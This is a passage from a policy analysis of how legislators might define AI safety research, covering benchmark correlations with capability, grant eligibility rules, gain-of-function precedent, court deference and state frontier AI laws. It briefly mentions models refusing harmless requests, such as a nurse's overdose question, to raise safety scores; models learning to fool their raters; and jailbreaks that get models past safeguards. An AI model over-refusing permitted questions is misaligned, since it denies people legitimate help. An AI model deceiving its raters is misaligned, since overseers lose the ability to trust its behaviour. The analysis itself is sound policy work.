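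The subject of a benchmark was a poor guide to the result. Resistance to attack is a single field, but a test built from misleading language questions had a correlation of 0.82, while tests of attempts to bypass safeguards had negative ones. Even the choice of formula mattered. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score, for which lower is better:

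Brier score = (calibration error)² + refinement

Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time and always states 90 percent confidence, while another is right 60 percent of the time and always states 60 percent. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, however, adds a refinement term to calibration error. That term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated. On the same questions, the Brier score correlated at 0.96 with accuracy across chat models, while calibration error alone correlated at 0.20. If a statute counted "research that improves calibration" as safety research, a regulator's choice of formula could decide whether ordinary capability work qualified.

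Ren and colleagues use these results to define AI safety research as a set of clear goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". They recommend that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, that designers look for safety properties with low correlations, and that developers claim safety progress only when they have improved safety relative to capability. They also warn that researchers may have an incentive to present capability work as safety research in grant applications.

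The definition applies to research goals rather than individual projects. A regulator who adopted it would measure how strongly each benchmark correlates with capability and include the research goals whose benchmarks have low correlations. In effect, this is a list definition that uses measurements to decide which goals are listed.

### What a legal cutoff would do

Suppose the law accepts a safety benchmark only if its correlation with capability is below 0.40. The regulator tests two candidates on five models:

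| | Capability | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 | 42 | 60 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 55 | 52 |
| Model 3 | 60 | 58 | 63 |
| Model 4 | 70 | 73 | 55 |
| Model 5 | 80 | 79 | 58 |
| Correlation with capability | – | 0.98 | −0.04 |

The law would reject benchmark A and accept benchmark B. These figures are ordinary correlations, which reflect the size of the gaps between scores. The rank correlations that Ren and colleagues used would be 1.0 for A and −0.1 for B. Both methods lead to the same result here, but the statute should specify which to use, because in closer cases they can give correlations on opposite sides of the cutoff.

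Rejecting benchmark A prevents a developer from claiming credit for a larger model. It also denies credit to a team that raised Model 3's score from 58 to 75 without changing its capability, because the cutoff applies to the benchmark rather than the team's work.

Accepting B may be a mistake too. If B's scores were random, the correlation would probably also be low. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. The regulator would still need other evidence that B measures safety.

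Five models are also far too few. A benchmark unrelated to capability would still show a correlation above 0.40 across five models about a quarter of the time by chance.

### Evidence from newer models

The *Safetywashing* results come from models available by mid-2024, nearly all of them open models much weaker than today's best systems. Two studies from 2026 support the general finding but give a drafter less confidence in any particular cutoff.

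In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior tended to correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks that had the same safety label. The correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behavior. The findings held when they separately analyzed models from before and after October 2024.

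They also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently, particularly for bias, for refusing harmful requests and for detecting unsafe content. The benchmarks may still be sound, since "bias" may cover several things. But if a law rewarded improvement in "bias", the outcome would depend on which benchmark the regulator used.

The scoring method also made a considerable difference. Whether two benchmarks matched in their use of an AI grader was a better predictor of how similarly they ranked models than whether they tested the same concept. The rankings from one multiple-choice test of refusals were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from the written refusal tests. A regulator could therefore change which research qualifies by changing a benchmark's answer format or grading method.

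Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. A developer could therefore improve its safety score by making a model refuse nearly anything that sounds dangerous, including a nurse's question about overdoses, and the capability score might barely change. A regulator that credits progress on refusals should also measure refusals of harmless requests.

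In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. On one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. If a fraction *p* of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" receives

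F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

With 52.7 percent of the records unsafe, that comes to 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

R-Judge also shows how much the result of a legal cutoff would depend on the choice of measure and models. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, so R-Judge would fail a 0.40 cutoff. If the regulator instead used the share of safe records that the model correctly labels safe, the correlation would be 0.16 and R-Judge would pass. But that measure would give a perfect score to a model that always answered "safe". The choice of models mattered just as much. The 0.16 correlation came from 20 models, but it had been 0.85 among the first nine that Wang and colleagues tested. They ran each model only once per benchmark and call their analyses exploratory.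 A regulator setting a cutoff would face the same difficulties, and companies would have money at stake.

### When safety and capability rise together

A safety improvement can be real even if it comes with greater capability. For example, a model that is better at medicine will give dangerous advice to fewer patients.

The usual reply is that a subsidy should go to problems that would otherwise remain unsolved. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should concentrate on safety problems that larger models do not solve, because capability researchers will solve the others. A 2023 preprint by Bengio and colleagues similarly suggests that some problems will not go away as AI becomes more capable, but the 2024 paper adds a way to check which ones. The argument is good for a tax credit but weaker for a safety research floor, because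 a developer might leave an important problem unsolved for several years while waiting for better models.

The reply also assumes that greater capability causes the improvement. A reader of the *Bitter Lesson* post, shash42, pointed out that more capable models may be safer because they came out later and their developers used more safety research. If so, a high correlation partly reflects the success of safety research, and withdrawing support could stop the progress. For example, if developers all began removing knowledge of biological weapons from their newest models, benchmarks of that knowledge would start to correlate positively with capability.

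adamk, one of the post's authors, agreed that the correlations do not establish cause and might not hold for future models, and called them "a practical starting point". He added that future safety methods should ideally make more safety properties improve along with capability. For a legal cutoff this creates an awkward result, because a method that succeeded and spread throughout the industry could push its own field over the limit. Losing eligibility may be acceptable once a problem is solved, but a regulator would need evidence that it is solved and that developers would keep using the method without the subsidy.

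### From benchmarks to projects

Correlation also ignores how much a benchmark score changes as capability rises. Suppose the five models in the earlier table scored 50, 50.5, 51, 51.5 and 52 on a third benchmark. The correlation with capability would be 1, but doubling capability from 40 to 80 would add only 2 points. A developer could claim little safety progress by training a larger model, and a safety method that added 20 points would stand out. A 0.40 cutoff would still reject the benchmark.

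Another reader of the post, nostalgebraist, suggested looking at the slope, meaning how many points the safety score rises for each point of capability. adamk accepted that a benchmark on which models barely differ may be less open to misuse even if its correlation is high. He said the study focused on correlations in order to apply one standard measure to every benchmark.

The slope can also help with a more basic objection, which is that a benchmark's correlation does not measure what any particular project achieved. On benchmark A, the five models' scores rise by about 0.92 points for each point of capability. A regulator could use this to estimate the safety gain that would come from capability alone, and credit a project only for the rest. In this example, two projects each start with Model 3:

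| | New safety method | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in capability | 1 | 10 |
| Gain on benchmark A | 12 | 12 |
| Gain expected from capability alone | 0.9 | 9.2 |
| Additional safety gain | 11.1 | 2.8 |

The larger model's additional gain of 2.8 points is no bigger than the ordinary differences between the five models and the trend, so it is weak evidence of a special safety benefit. The new method's 11.1 points are much harder to explain by such differences. The calculation converts the capability gain into points on the safety test before subtracting it, so it avoids comparing points on two different tests. This approach is much closer to what Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed than a cutoff for benchmarks is, and it would let a team qualify even when its benchmark correlates with capability.

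A similar experiment can test the safety benchmark itself. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) suggests changing a model's apparent personality traits and measuring how its safety and capability scores respond. If the safety score changes while the capability score stays the same, the safety benchmark probably measures something besides capability.

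Neither calculation works for research without a suitable score. Ren and colleagues left out transparency research because it had no well-established benchmarks. Much interpretability work would therefore be hard to credit. An evaluation that reveals a dangerous capability does not itself make the model safer or more capable, and neither does a failed experiment, even if other researchers learn from it. Under a floor, developers would have reason to neglect such work.

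Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves consider it simplistic to demand that all safety work show a direct reduction in risk. They point out that accidents in complex systems have many indirect causes, including production pressure and poor safety culture. Better procedures for halting a dangerous training run, which section 41 might exclude as management studies, would not improve a benchmark score either.

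### Waiting for the effect

Some effects appear years after the developer has spent the money, when the tax filing for that spending is long past due. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) notes that the consequences of new technologies are hard to predict, and gives nuclear power as an example of a peaceful use that came from military research. The people best placed to predict the effects often want more development than the regulator does, so they have little reason to report truthfully.

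A law could reduce the delay by measuring a method's effect on a model at the end of the project, instead of its eventual effect on society. This would reward methods that work on present systems, even if they fail on later ones. Legislators could also pay in stages, with an ordinary credit in the year of the spending and a further payment if an independent laboratory reproduces the safety gain on newer models three years later.

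Staged payment is more difficult under a spending floor. Suppose a developer provisionally counts $100 million of research toward the floor, and the regulator later finds that the research had no measurable safety benefit. The regulator could require an extra $100 million of safety research the following year, but this would penalize the developer for trying something uncertain, and a cautious company would choose projects with predictable, modest results. A prize largely avoids this problem because the organizers pay only after they have seen the result.

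### Choosing favorable tests

A developer that can choose its own benchmarks will choose the ones that make its work look best. Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for reporting results from part of a bias benchmark, BBQ, as a measure of safety. BBQ's designers included that part as an ordinary question-answering test for comparison, and scores on it had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. Desai and colleagues later found that BBQ's accuracy score tracks reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks, and that it is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

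Choice is a problem even without a misleading benchmark. Suppose a project has no effect on safety, and each of 20 independent tests has a 5 percent chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one of them shows an improvement is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

A developer that ran all 20 and reported the best one would have a result to show nearly two times in three.

Weaknesses in the available benchmarks make this worse. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that only 16 percent used statistical tests when comparing models. About half tested abstract qualities such as "harmlessness" without a clear, uncontested definition, and 38 percent reused material from existing benchmarks or exams, which a model may already have seen in training. They warn that weak links between a test and the quality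 it is meant to measure can lead to poorly supported policies. The review covered benchmarks of all kinds, so the percentages may differ for safety benchmarks alone, but a regulator should not assume that a published benchmark is ready for legal use.

The regulator should choose the benchmarks and the comparison models before the work begins. A developer that could pick the models itself could make almost any benchmark eligible. Suppose it added to the earlier table two weak models with unusually heavy safety training, which scored 40 and 50 on capability and 80 and 78 on benchmark A. The correlation between the two sets of scores would fall from 0.98 to just under 0.40. Developers should also have to report the exact version of each model and how they tested it, the kind of disclosure that *Frontier Lag* (2026) recommends for academic studies of AI capability.

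Fixed benchmarks create a different problem, because developers would train their models for those tests. The regulator could keep some questions secret, replace them regularly and have an independent laboratory run the tests. The testing need not be expensive. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of processing on a high-end Nvidia chip, which is trivial for a frontier developer. Writing new questions that measure the same quality as the old ones is harder.

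An effect test may be more practical if it measures only capability. Capability benchmarks agree with one another much better than safety benchmarks do, so regulators can have more confidence in them. A project would qualify under a list or a purpose test, but would lose its eligibility if it raised the model's capability by more than a set amount, such as a tenth of the gain between the developer's last two models. If that gain was 10 points, the new safety method in the earlier example would keep its credit and the larger model would not. Interpretability research and evaluations could qualify without a safety score. The regulator would have to test related projects together, because a developer could otherwise avoid the limit by dividing one large capability project into ten small ones. It would also have to run the capability tests itself or appoint an independent tester, since developers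 would benefit from a low score.

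## Project-by-project decisions by expert reviewers

A legislature can also write a short definition that states an aim, such as reducing the risk that AI systems cause serious harm, and have qualified reviewers decide from each project plan whether the project serves that aim. Grant programs for AI safety research already choose projects in much the same way.

The main argument for expert review is that reviewers can use facts that no general rule anticipates. Suppose two teams each want to train a model on human ratings. The first wants to find out whether the model learns to fool its raters, and the second wants customers to like the answers more. Both projects could fall in the same research field and spending category, but a reviewer could tell them apart by the experiments each team plans to run. The reviewer could also question the team, ask for changes or point out that someone has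 already solved the problem. The National Research Council took a similar view of defense basic research, which it said depended more on experienced program managers than on the official definition.

### What three grant programs accept

The National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years to US universities and nonprofits. The program covered systems with machine learning components, and applicants had to state precisely what "safe" meant for their system and how they would prove it. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that pays for basic research, ruled out four kinds of proposal:

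- applying existing machine learning methods without addressing safety characteristics such as robustness or rare extreme events;
- studying these systems without also studying their safety;
- increasing safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better results on standard performance measures, such as accuracy;
- securing systems against adversaries.

The National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* announced awards under the program. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, they went to 11 projects, which is an average of about $1 million each.

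Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy, ran a larger program. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) set aside roughly $40 million for technical safety research over five months. The request lists 21 research areas but allows some work outside them, and the funder acknowledges that its choice of areas is biased toward those its evaluators know.

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the 21 areas, gives most of them their own eligibility rules. For example, a project on jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) must look for cases in which the model competently pursues a forbidden goal, not ones in which it misunderstands or makes things up. A method for making a model forget dangerous facts must withstand an attacker who has full access to the model's parameters. Each area's rules are in effect a small definition of safety research,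 and most are too technical for a legislature to write or keep current.

The third program, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, has the broadest wording. Governments, charities and companies back the fund, which awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* makes research eligible if it "contributes to AI alignment and control". A separate document lists priorities, and the institute encourages researchers who are unsure to apply and let it decide. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) extends the scope to governance studies that fit the priorities, to research on new threats, and to security and data privacy work linked to AI safety and security risks.

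| | National Science Foundation | Open Philanthropy | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical grant | Up to $1.5 million | $50,000 to $5 million | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Companies eligible | No | Call centers on academic and nonprofit research | Yes, on separate terms |
| Security against attackers | Excluded | Jailbreaks are a favored topic | Included if linked to AI safety |
| Capability spillover | Excludes safety gained mainly through better standard performance | No general rule, but some areas exclude failures that better models should fix | No rule in the guidance |
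| Who decides | NSF officials, after outside review | The funder's own evaluators | A selection board, after an independent panel |
| Time to decide | Six months (target) | About two months after a full proposal | Up to ten weeks after the first deadline |

A team that proposed a new defense against jailbreaks could therefore be ineligible at the NSF and welcome at Open Philanthropy, while in Britain its eligibility could depend on the selection board's view. These differences do little harm when funders have different goals and a rejected team can apply elsewhere, but they would be a serious defect if one law governed all three programs.

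### How the programs treat capability spillover

None of the three calls sets a limit on capability spillover. The NSF's exclusion depends on how a project makes a system safer, not on the project's other effects. A project that reduces a driverless car's crashes by making its vision more accurate is out of scope, but one that trains the car to detect unfamiliar conditions can qualify even if the car's vision also becomes more accurate. NSF reviewers would probably reject the part of preference training that makes a model safer by making its answers more accurate.

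Open Philanthropy's rule on jailbreaks leaves out incompetent failures because Open Philanthropy expects them to disappear as developers make their models more capable. Bengio and colleagues made the same argument about problems that capability work would leave unsolved, but here a reviewer applies it to one project at a time and does not need a correlation across dozens of models.

The guide applies a similar test to research on "externalizing reasoning", which aims to build models that can do little in a single step but much more when they write out their reasoning in plain language. A proposal must go further than commercial researchers already have reason to. Successful work would raise a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks when it reasons at length, so a rule that disqualified any large capability gain could exclude it. A specialist can see why the work might still make models easier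 to supervise, since people can read the reasoning. The guide also invites work on drawing out a model's full abilities during safety tests, and acknowledges that strong versions of this work could improve the model's performance.

The British guidance may even favor work with commercial value. Under one of its five criteria, applicants are asked to consider how their research fits the needs of industry or regulators. That helps good ideas reach real systems, but developers are likely to pay for some of this work themselves.

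The UK AI Security Institute's earlier Challenge Fund, which made grants of £50,000 to £200,000, asked applicants to propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This condition directly addresses relabeling, since the developer in the example above would do its $700 million of preference training anyway. The condition is easier to apply to a university group with no other source of money than to a company with a $10 billion research budget, which could afford almost any safety project and can always claim that it would not otherwise have done the one it proposed.

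### Why loose wording works for grants

A grant program has much less need for a precise definition of AI safety research because proposals compete for funding. When it is doubtful that a proposal is about safety, reviewers can fund a better one without deciding whether the doubtful one qualifies. The NSF also scores every proposal on intellectual merit and benefit to society, so a project can be within scope and still be turned down.

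Under a safety research floor or an uncapped tax credit, every qualifying project counts, however weak it is. Reviewers would have to decide yes or no in each doubtful case, with the developer's money at stake. A rejected grant applicant generally has no right to the money, but a company that loses a credit or faces a fine can go to court. Loose wording has worked in grant programs, but that is therefore weak evidence that it would work in a tax law.

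Experts also disagree more than this approach assumes. In 2018, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues reported an experiment in which 43 scientists scored 25 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Different reviewers' scores for the same application were hardly closer than scores for different applications. Eligibility should be easier to judge than quality, which these scientists were scoring, but a law that relies on expert judgment should still have at least two people judge each disputed project independently. Open Philanthropy concedes that it "may lack the expertise" to recognize useful proposals in three of its areas, including new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems.

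### H.R. 6402 and an undefined term

H.R. 6402, the U.S. Congress' *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* (2025), is a bill before the US House that would have the National Academy of Sciences set up a grant program to encourage "the development of safe AI models and safe AI research". It doesn't define these terms or say in any more detail what the grants are for. Representative Kevin Kiley introduced the bill on December 3, 2025.

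The closest thing to a definition is a policy statement that AI should develop in a way that ensures "security, reliability, and consonance with human values". Product development can serve all three. "Safe AI research" could mean research on making AI safe, or AI research that a laboratory conducts safely, such as training a powerful model behind good security. The program would also pay for "safe AI models", so it could fund the training of a new model if the academy considered the model safe.

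The bill leaves the academy to fill the gap with two documents, neither of which has to define safe AI research. The academy would first consult industry, government and universities, take public comments, and publish guiding principles and ethical considerations. Within a year of enactment, it would also send two congressional committees a detailed proposal with a budget, the areas that need more research, and a way to judge whether grant recipients achieved what they promised.

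This procedure has some merit because Congress would see a plan before appropriating any money, since the bill provides none, and the academy knows more about the science than a committee's staff. However, the bill makes the program subject only to the guiding principles, so Congress would not have to approve the proposal's account of what qualifies. An amendment could require the academy to propose a definition, with examples of projects that fall just inside and just outside it. Legislators could then object to particular examples before the program awards its first grant.

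Kiley and Representative Sylvia Garcia introduced a nearly identical bill, H.R. 6088, in October 2023, but it did not become law. Its text, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies as *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants*, uses the same undefined terms. The new bill still doesn't define them, although funders had published several usable eligibility rules in the meantime.

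### What "gain-of-function" meant

In virology, the public and the reviewers have understood a funding condition on gain-of-function research differently. In its general sense, gain-of-function research is any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, such as altering bacteria to produce insulin. The US government wanted to restrict only a small, dangerous part of this research, and it has used four main definitions of that part since 2014.

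| Date | Term | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Gain-of-function research | Projects reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible among mammals through the air |
| December 2017 | Enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | A pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans, as a result of enhancement |
| May 2024 | Pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential | A broader class, which included pathogens that experiments had made able to evade existing immunity |
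| May 2025 | Dangerous gain-of-function research | Work on disease-causing agents or toxins that could have significant consequences for society and seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes |

The 2014 definition was part of a funding pause. The Department of Health and Human Services replaced it in 2017 with a framework that sent the riskiest proposals to a special panel. The framework did not treat naturally occurring pathogens as enhanced, and it exempted some work on surveillance and vaccines.

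The best-known dispute concerned an NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Researchers there gave a known bat coronavirus the spike proteins of other bat coronaviruses. In one experiment, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH had reviewed the research plan and decided it did not fit the 2017 definition because the bat viruses had not been shown to infect humans.

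Critics, including Senator Rand Paul and the microbiologist Richard Ebright, said this was plainly gain-of-function research. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that made the grant, told Paul in 2021 that it was not. Both answers were defensible, because Paul used the general meaning of the term and Fauci used the official one. In May 2024 Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, told a House subcommittee that the answer depended on the definition, and that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in the generic sense.

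Apart from the confusion over the name, the official definition was weak because it required reviewers to predict whether an experiment would produce a dangerous human pathogen. Reviewers took the lack of evidence about human infection as a reason to exclude the work. In January 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had not explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant in the framework that reviewers were applying.

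The White House's 2024 policy lowered the thresholds, so a pathogen no longer had to be "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent. It also applied regardless of which organism the researchers started from. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and supplied the fourth definition. That definition's phrase "seek or achieve" combines a purpose test with an effect test, so it can cover a project because of what the researchers wanted or what they happened to produce.

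Under an AI law, developers would benefit when their work falls inside the definition, whereas virologists benefit when theirs falls outside. But the same argument could easily arise. A developer could truthfully report that its preference training met the legal definition of safety research, while critics said that nobody in the field would call it that. A distinct legal term, such as "qualifying safety research", would at least show that the two sides were using different definitions. The drafter should also avoid limiting the term to "demonstrated" risks, which would exclude research into whether a suspected danger is real.

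### Who has the last word on an undefined term

If a US statute leaves "AI safety research" undefined, someone has to decide what it means when a developer and the agency disagree. Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that for 40 years, federal courts generally had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, under a doctrine named after the 1984 *Chevron* case. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts must now use their independent judgment, and may not defer to an agency simply because the statute is ambiguous.

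Suppose Congress requires developers to spend 10 percent of their research budgets on "AI safety research", and the agency in charge issues a rule that excludes preference training from the definition. A developer sues. Under *Chevron* the agency would probably have won, because its reading is reasonable. Now the judge has to find the best reading of the statute, and could well decide that training a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety research. The agency's expertise may still persuade the judge, but the judge does not have to accept its view.

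Congress can largely avoid this by expressly giving the agency power to define the term. Under the opinion, some statutes delegate discretion to agencies, including those that "expressly delegate" the authority to give meaning to a particular term. Others let an agency fill in the details of a scheme, or use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, the majority offered reassurance that courts would review such statutes as they had before. Hickman and Wildermuth (2025), in the *New York University Law Review*, note that some readers took two paragraphs of the opinion to leave agencies more discretion than the rest of it might suggest.

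*Batterton v. Francis* (1977), the case that the Court cited for express delegation, concerned a welfare program for the children of unemployed fathers. Congress had told a cabinet secretary to set the standards for "unemployment", so the Court asked only whether the secretary had stayed within that authority and acted rationally. A safety research law could likewise cover "AI safety research, as the Secretary defines it by regulation". ARI's proposal for the Treasury to administer its credit would need wording of this kind, because permission to consult other agencies on definitions does not clearly include the power to set them.

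The exception's exact scope is uncertain. A post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, finds that the cases and statutes the Court cited for it offer less guidance than readers might have hoped. A careful drafter would therefore write the delegation in plain words and set its limits. The statute could state the aim and bar the agency from counting work whose main result is a more capable model. A court could enforce that boundary without deciding which research fields matter.

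Limits also help a federal law satisfy a separate constitutional rule that Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has applied this rule leniently for decades, and a stated aim would probably satisfy it. *Loper Bright* concerns federal agencies, so a state law such as Becker's proposed floor in California would fall under the state's own rules on deference.

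### Handing the decision to a private body

Much of the expertise on AI safety is outside government, so a legislature might want a scientific society or a standards organization to decide what counts as safety research. The National Academy of Sciences, for example, is a private nonprofit, although Congress chartered it in 1863. US law lets private bodies advise the government but restricts their power to bind other people. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set hours and wages for the rest of the industry.

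The Court is more permissive when an agency keeps control. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a telephone subsidy program in which a private company calculates figures that determine what carriers must pay. The Federal Communications Commission can revise those figures and makes the final decision, so the company's role is advisory.

The academy could therefore draft a definition for a safety research floor if a government agency reviewed it, took comments and adopted it. A statute that required developers to follow whatever definition the academy published would be much more exposed to challenge. The same concern applies to a law that adopted a research list such as the Singapore Consensus "as revised from time to time", because whoever revised the list could then change companies' legal duties. H.R. 6402 is less vulnerable on this point because it would have the academy award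 grants, and nobody would have to apply for one.

### Delay, conflicts of interest and secrecy

Expert review takes time. The NSF aims to decide within six months, which is reasonable for a three-year university project, but a developer may want to start an experiment next week on a model that it will replace by the summer. Open Philanthropy predicted in its call that 2025 might bring several record-setting AI systems only weeks or months apart. If a project could not count as safety research until reviewers had approved it, a developer would have a reason to choose slower and more predictable research.

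Reviewers may also have conflicts of interest. The UK AI Security Institute lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the Alignment Project's backers, and its expert advisers include a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria. This is a modest problem when companies are helping to pay for other people's research, and the companies may know which questions matter. It would be much more serious if reviewers were deciding whether OpenAI or a competitor had met a legal duty. Many people qualified to judge frontier safety research have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one.

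The grant programs have useful safeguards. The NSF made every award decision itself, let its philanthropic partners only observe, and barred their employees from taking part in proposals. The British institute assigns a researcher to help each shortlisted team improve its application, then keeps that person off the final panel to avoid what it calls advocacy bias. A safety law could also ban reviewers from judging the work of a recent employer or its direct competitors. A stricter ban would leave fewer qualified reviewers, so the agency would probably need well-paid permanent staff.

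Developers will not want outsiders to read plans for unreleased models, but the public cannot judge decisions it never sees. The NSF keeps reviews confidential, although it sends applicants copies without the reviewers' names. The British program gives unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback. That is tolerable for a grant, but a developer told that $50 million of its research does not count needs to know why. The agency should publish a short reason for each decision after removing commercial secrets. Over several years, these decisions would give developers examples to plan around, much as a list would.

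### The number of projects

The hardest practical problem is probably the number of reviews. The developer in the earlier example has to show $1 billion of qualifying research. If its projects were about $1 million each, the size of the NSF's awards, it would have 1,000 of them. The NSF usually has three to ten outside experts read each proposal, so the same procedure would take 3,000 to 10,000 expert readings a year for one company. Frontier experiments may be much larger because they use a lot of computing. At $10 million each, there would be only 100 projects. A company could also split or combine its projects to suit the rules.

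Congress tried something similar in 2010 with a one-time tax credit for small biotechnology companies. Health officials had to judge whether each project showed a reasonable potential to produce new therapies or meet certain other goals, and the law gave the government 30 days to decide on each application. The government approved more than 4,000 projects at nearly 3,000 companies. Because Congress capped the total at $1 billion, no project received more than about $244,000. Experts can evidently process thousands of applications in a few months, but a test that so many projects pass does little to direct money to the best ones.

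### Advance rulings

With an advance ruling, a company would know whether a project counts before spending the money, which would restore much of the predictability that a list offers. The orphan drug credit already works similarly. The Food and Drug Administration, whose officials have medical knowledge, decides whether a drug is for a rare disease, and the tax authorities check the costs. The company can claim the credit only for testing done after the agency's decision. Australia also lets companies ask for an advance finding on whether their activities are eligible for its research tax incentive.

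For AI safety, a developer could submit the short written plan suggested earlier and the expected cost. A favorable ruling would bind the agency for two or three years, as long as the team did the work described. If the team found that its method also made the model much better at writing software and changed the project to pursue that, the ruling would lapse.

Rulings would be most useful for large or unusual projects. A developer would have little reason to request one for work that clearly qualifies, and might prefer not to if the work clearly falls outside the definition. The agency could require a ruling for any project above, say, $20 million and make it optional for the rest. It should set a deadline for its rulings, but a missed deadline should not count as approval, because a company could then submit hundreds of plans at once and wait for the deadline to pass.

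### Sampling

For smaller projects, the agency could let the developer classify its own work and have experts examine a random sample afterward. Suppose the developer claims 1,000 projects of $1 million each, and 700 of them are preference training that reviewers would reject. Reviewers examine a sample of 50 and find 35 that do not qualify.

If the agency strikes out only the 35 failed projects it found, the developer loses $35 million and can still count $965 million. A company would take that risk every year. If the agency instead applies the 70 percent failure rate to the whole claim, only $300 million counts, which is the amount the developer spent on its dedicated safety teams.

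A sample of 50 is not exact. The usual margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.13

so the true failure rate probably lies between 57 and 83 percent. To be fair to the developer, the agency could apply the lower figure. It would then disallow $570 million and leave $430 million, still far below the required $1 billion. The developer could ask for a larger sample if it thought that the first one was unlucky.

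When projects differ greatly in size, experts should review all of the largest ones and a sample of the others, because a random sample of all projects could miss a $200 million training run. The agency must draw the sample after the developer has filed its classifications, so that the company cannot prepare only the files it knows experts will read. With three reviewers for each of the 50 projects, the agency would need 150 expert readings instead of at least 3,000. A small group could do that work on the developer's premises, so plans for unreleased models would never have to leave the building.

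## The case for regulating results instead of research

Legislators could avoid defining safety research by requiring developers to make their AI systems safe and letting the developers decide what research that takes. Developers would then gain nothing by relabeling other work as safety research, because their legal duties would not depend on how they classified their work.

The main argument for regulating results is that spending money on safety research does not show that risk fell. Suppose two developers with equal research budgets need to stop their models from helping people make biological weapons. One spends $300 million on an interpretability project that fails, while the other spends $20 million on a filter that blocks nearly every dangerous question. The first developer is closer to meeting a legal minimum for safety research spending, but the second has the safer model. A law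 based on tests of the models would favor the second developer.

Developers can also reduce risk without doing research, for example by delaying a model or limiting who can use it. In Gan's model, slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, but it also prolongs exposure to the dangers of each stage. A research tax credit would pay nothing for a delay, even if the delay made a disaster less likely.

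US car safety law shows how a rule on results can work. Since 1968 it has required seat belts in new passenger cars. Congress did not have to define car safety research, because an inspector can see whether a car has belts.

### What three state laws define

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that leave research to the developer. Their key definitions concern which companies and models the laws cover and which harms they are meant to prevent.

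California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk by its outcome, as one that could lead to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, these companies must publish a plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, update it every year, and issue a report before releasing a new model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million.

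CSIS found that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share a core requirement that developers publish a safety framework, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois requires an outside audit, while California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used one.

These laws only partly regulate results, because none sets a maximum level of risk. A developer could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. Brookings notes that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claim to do, so it may not lead to much new research.

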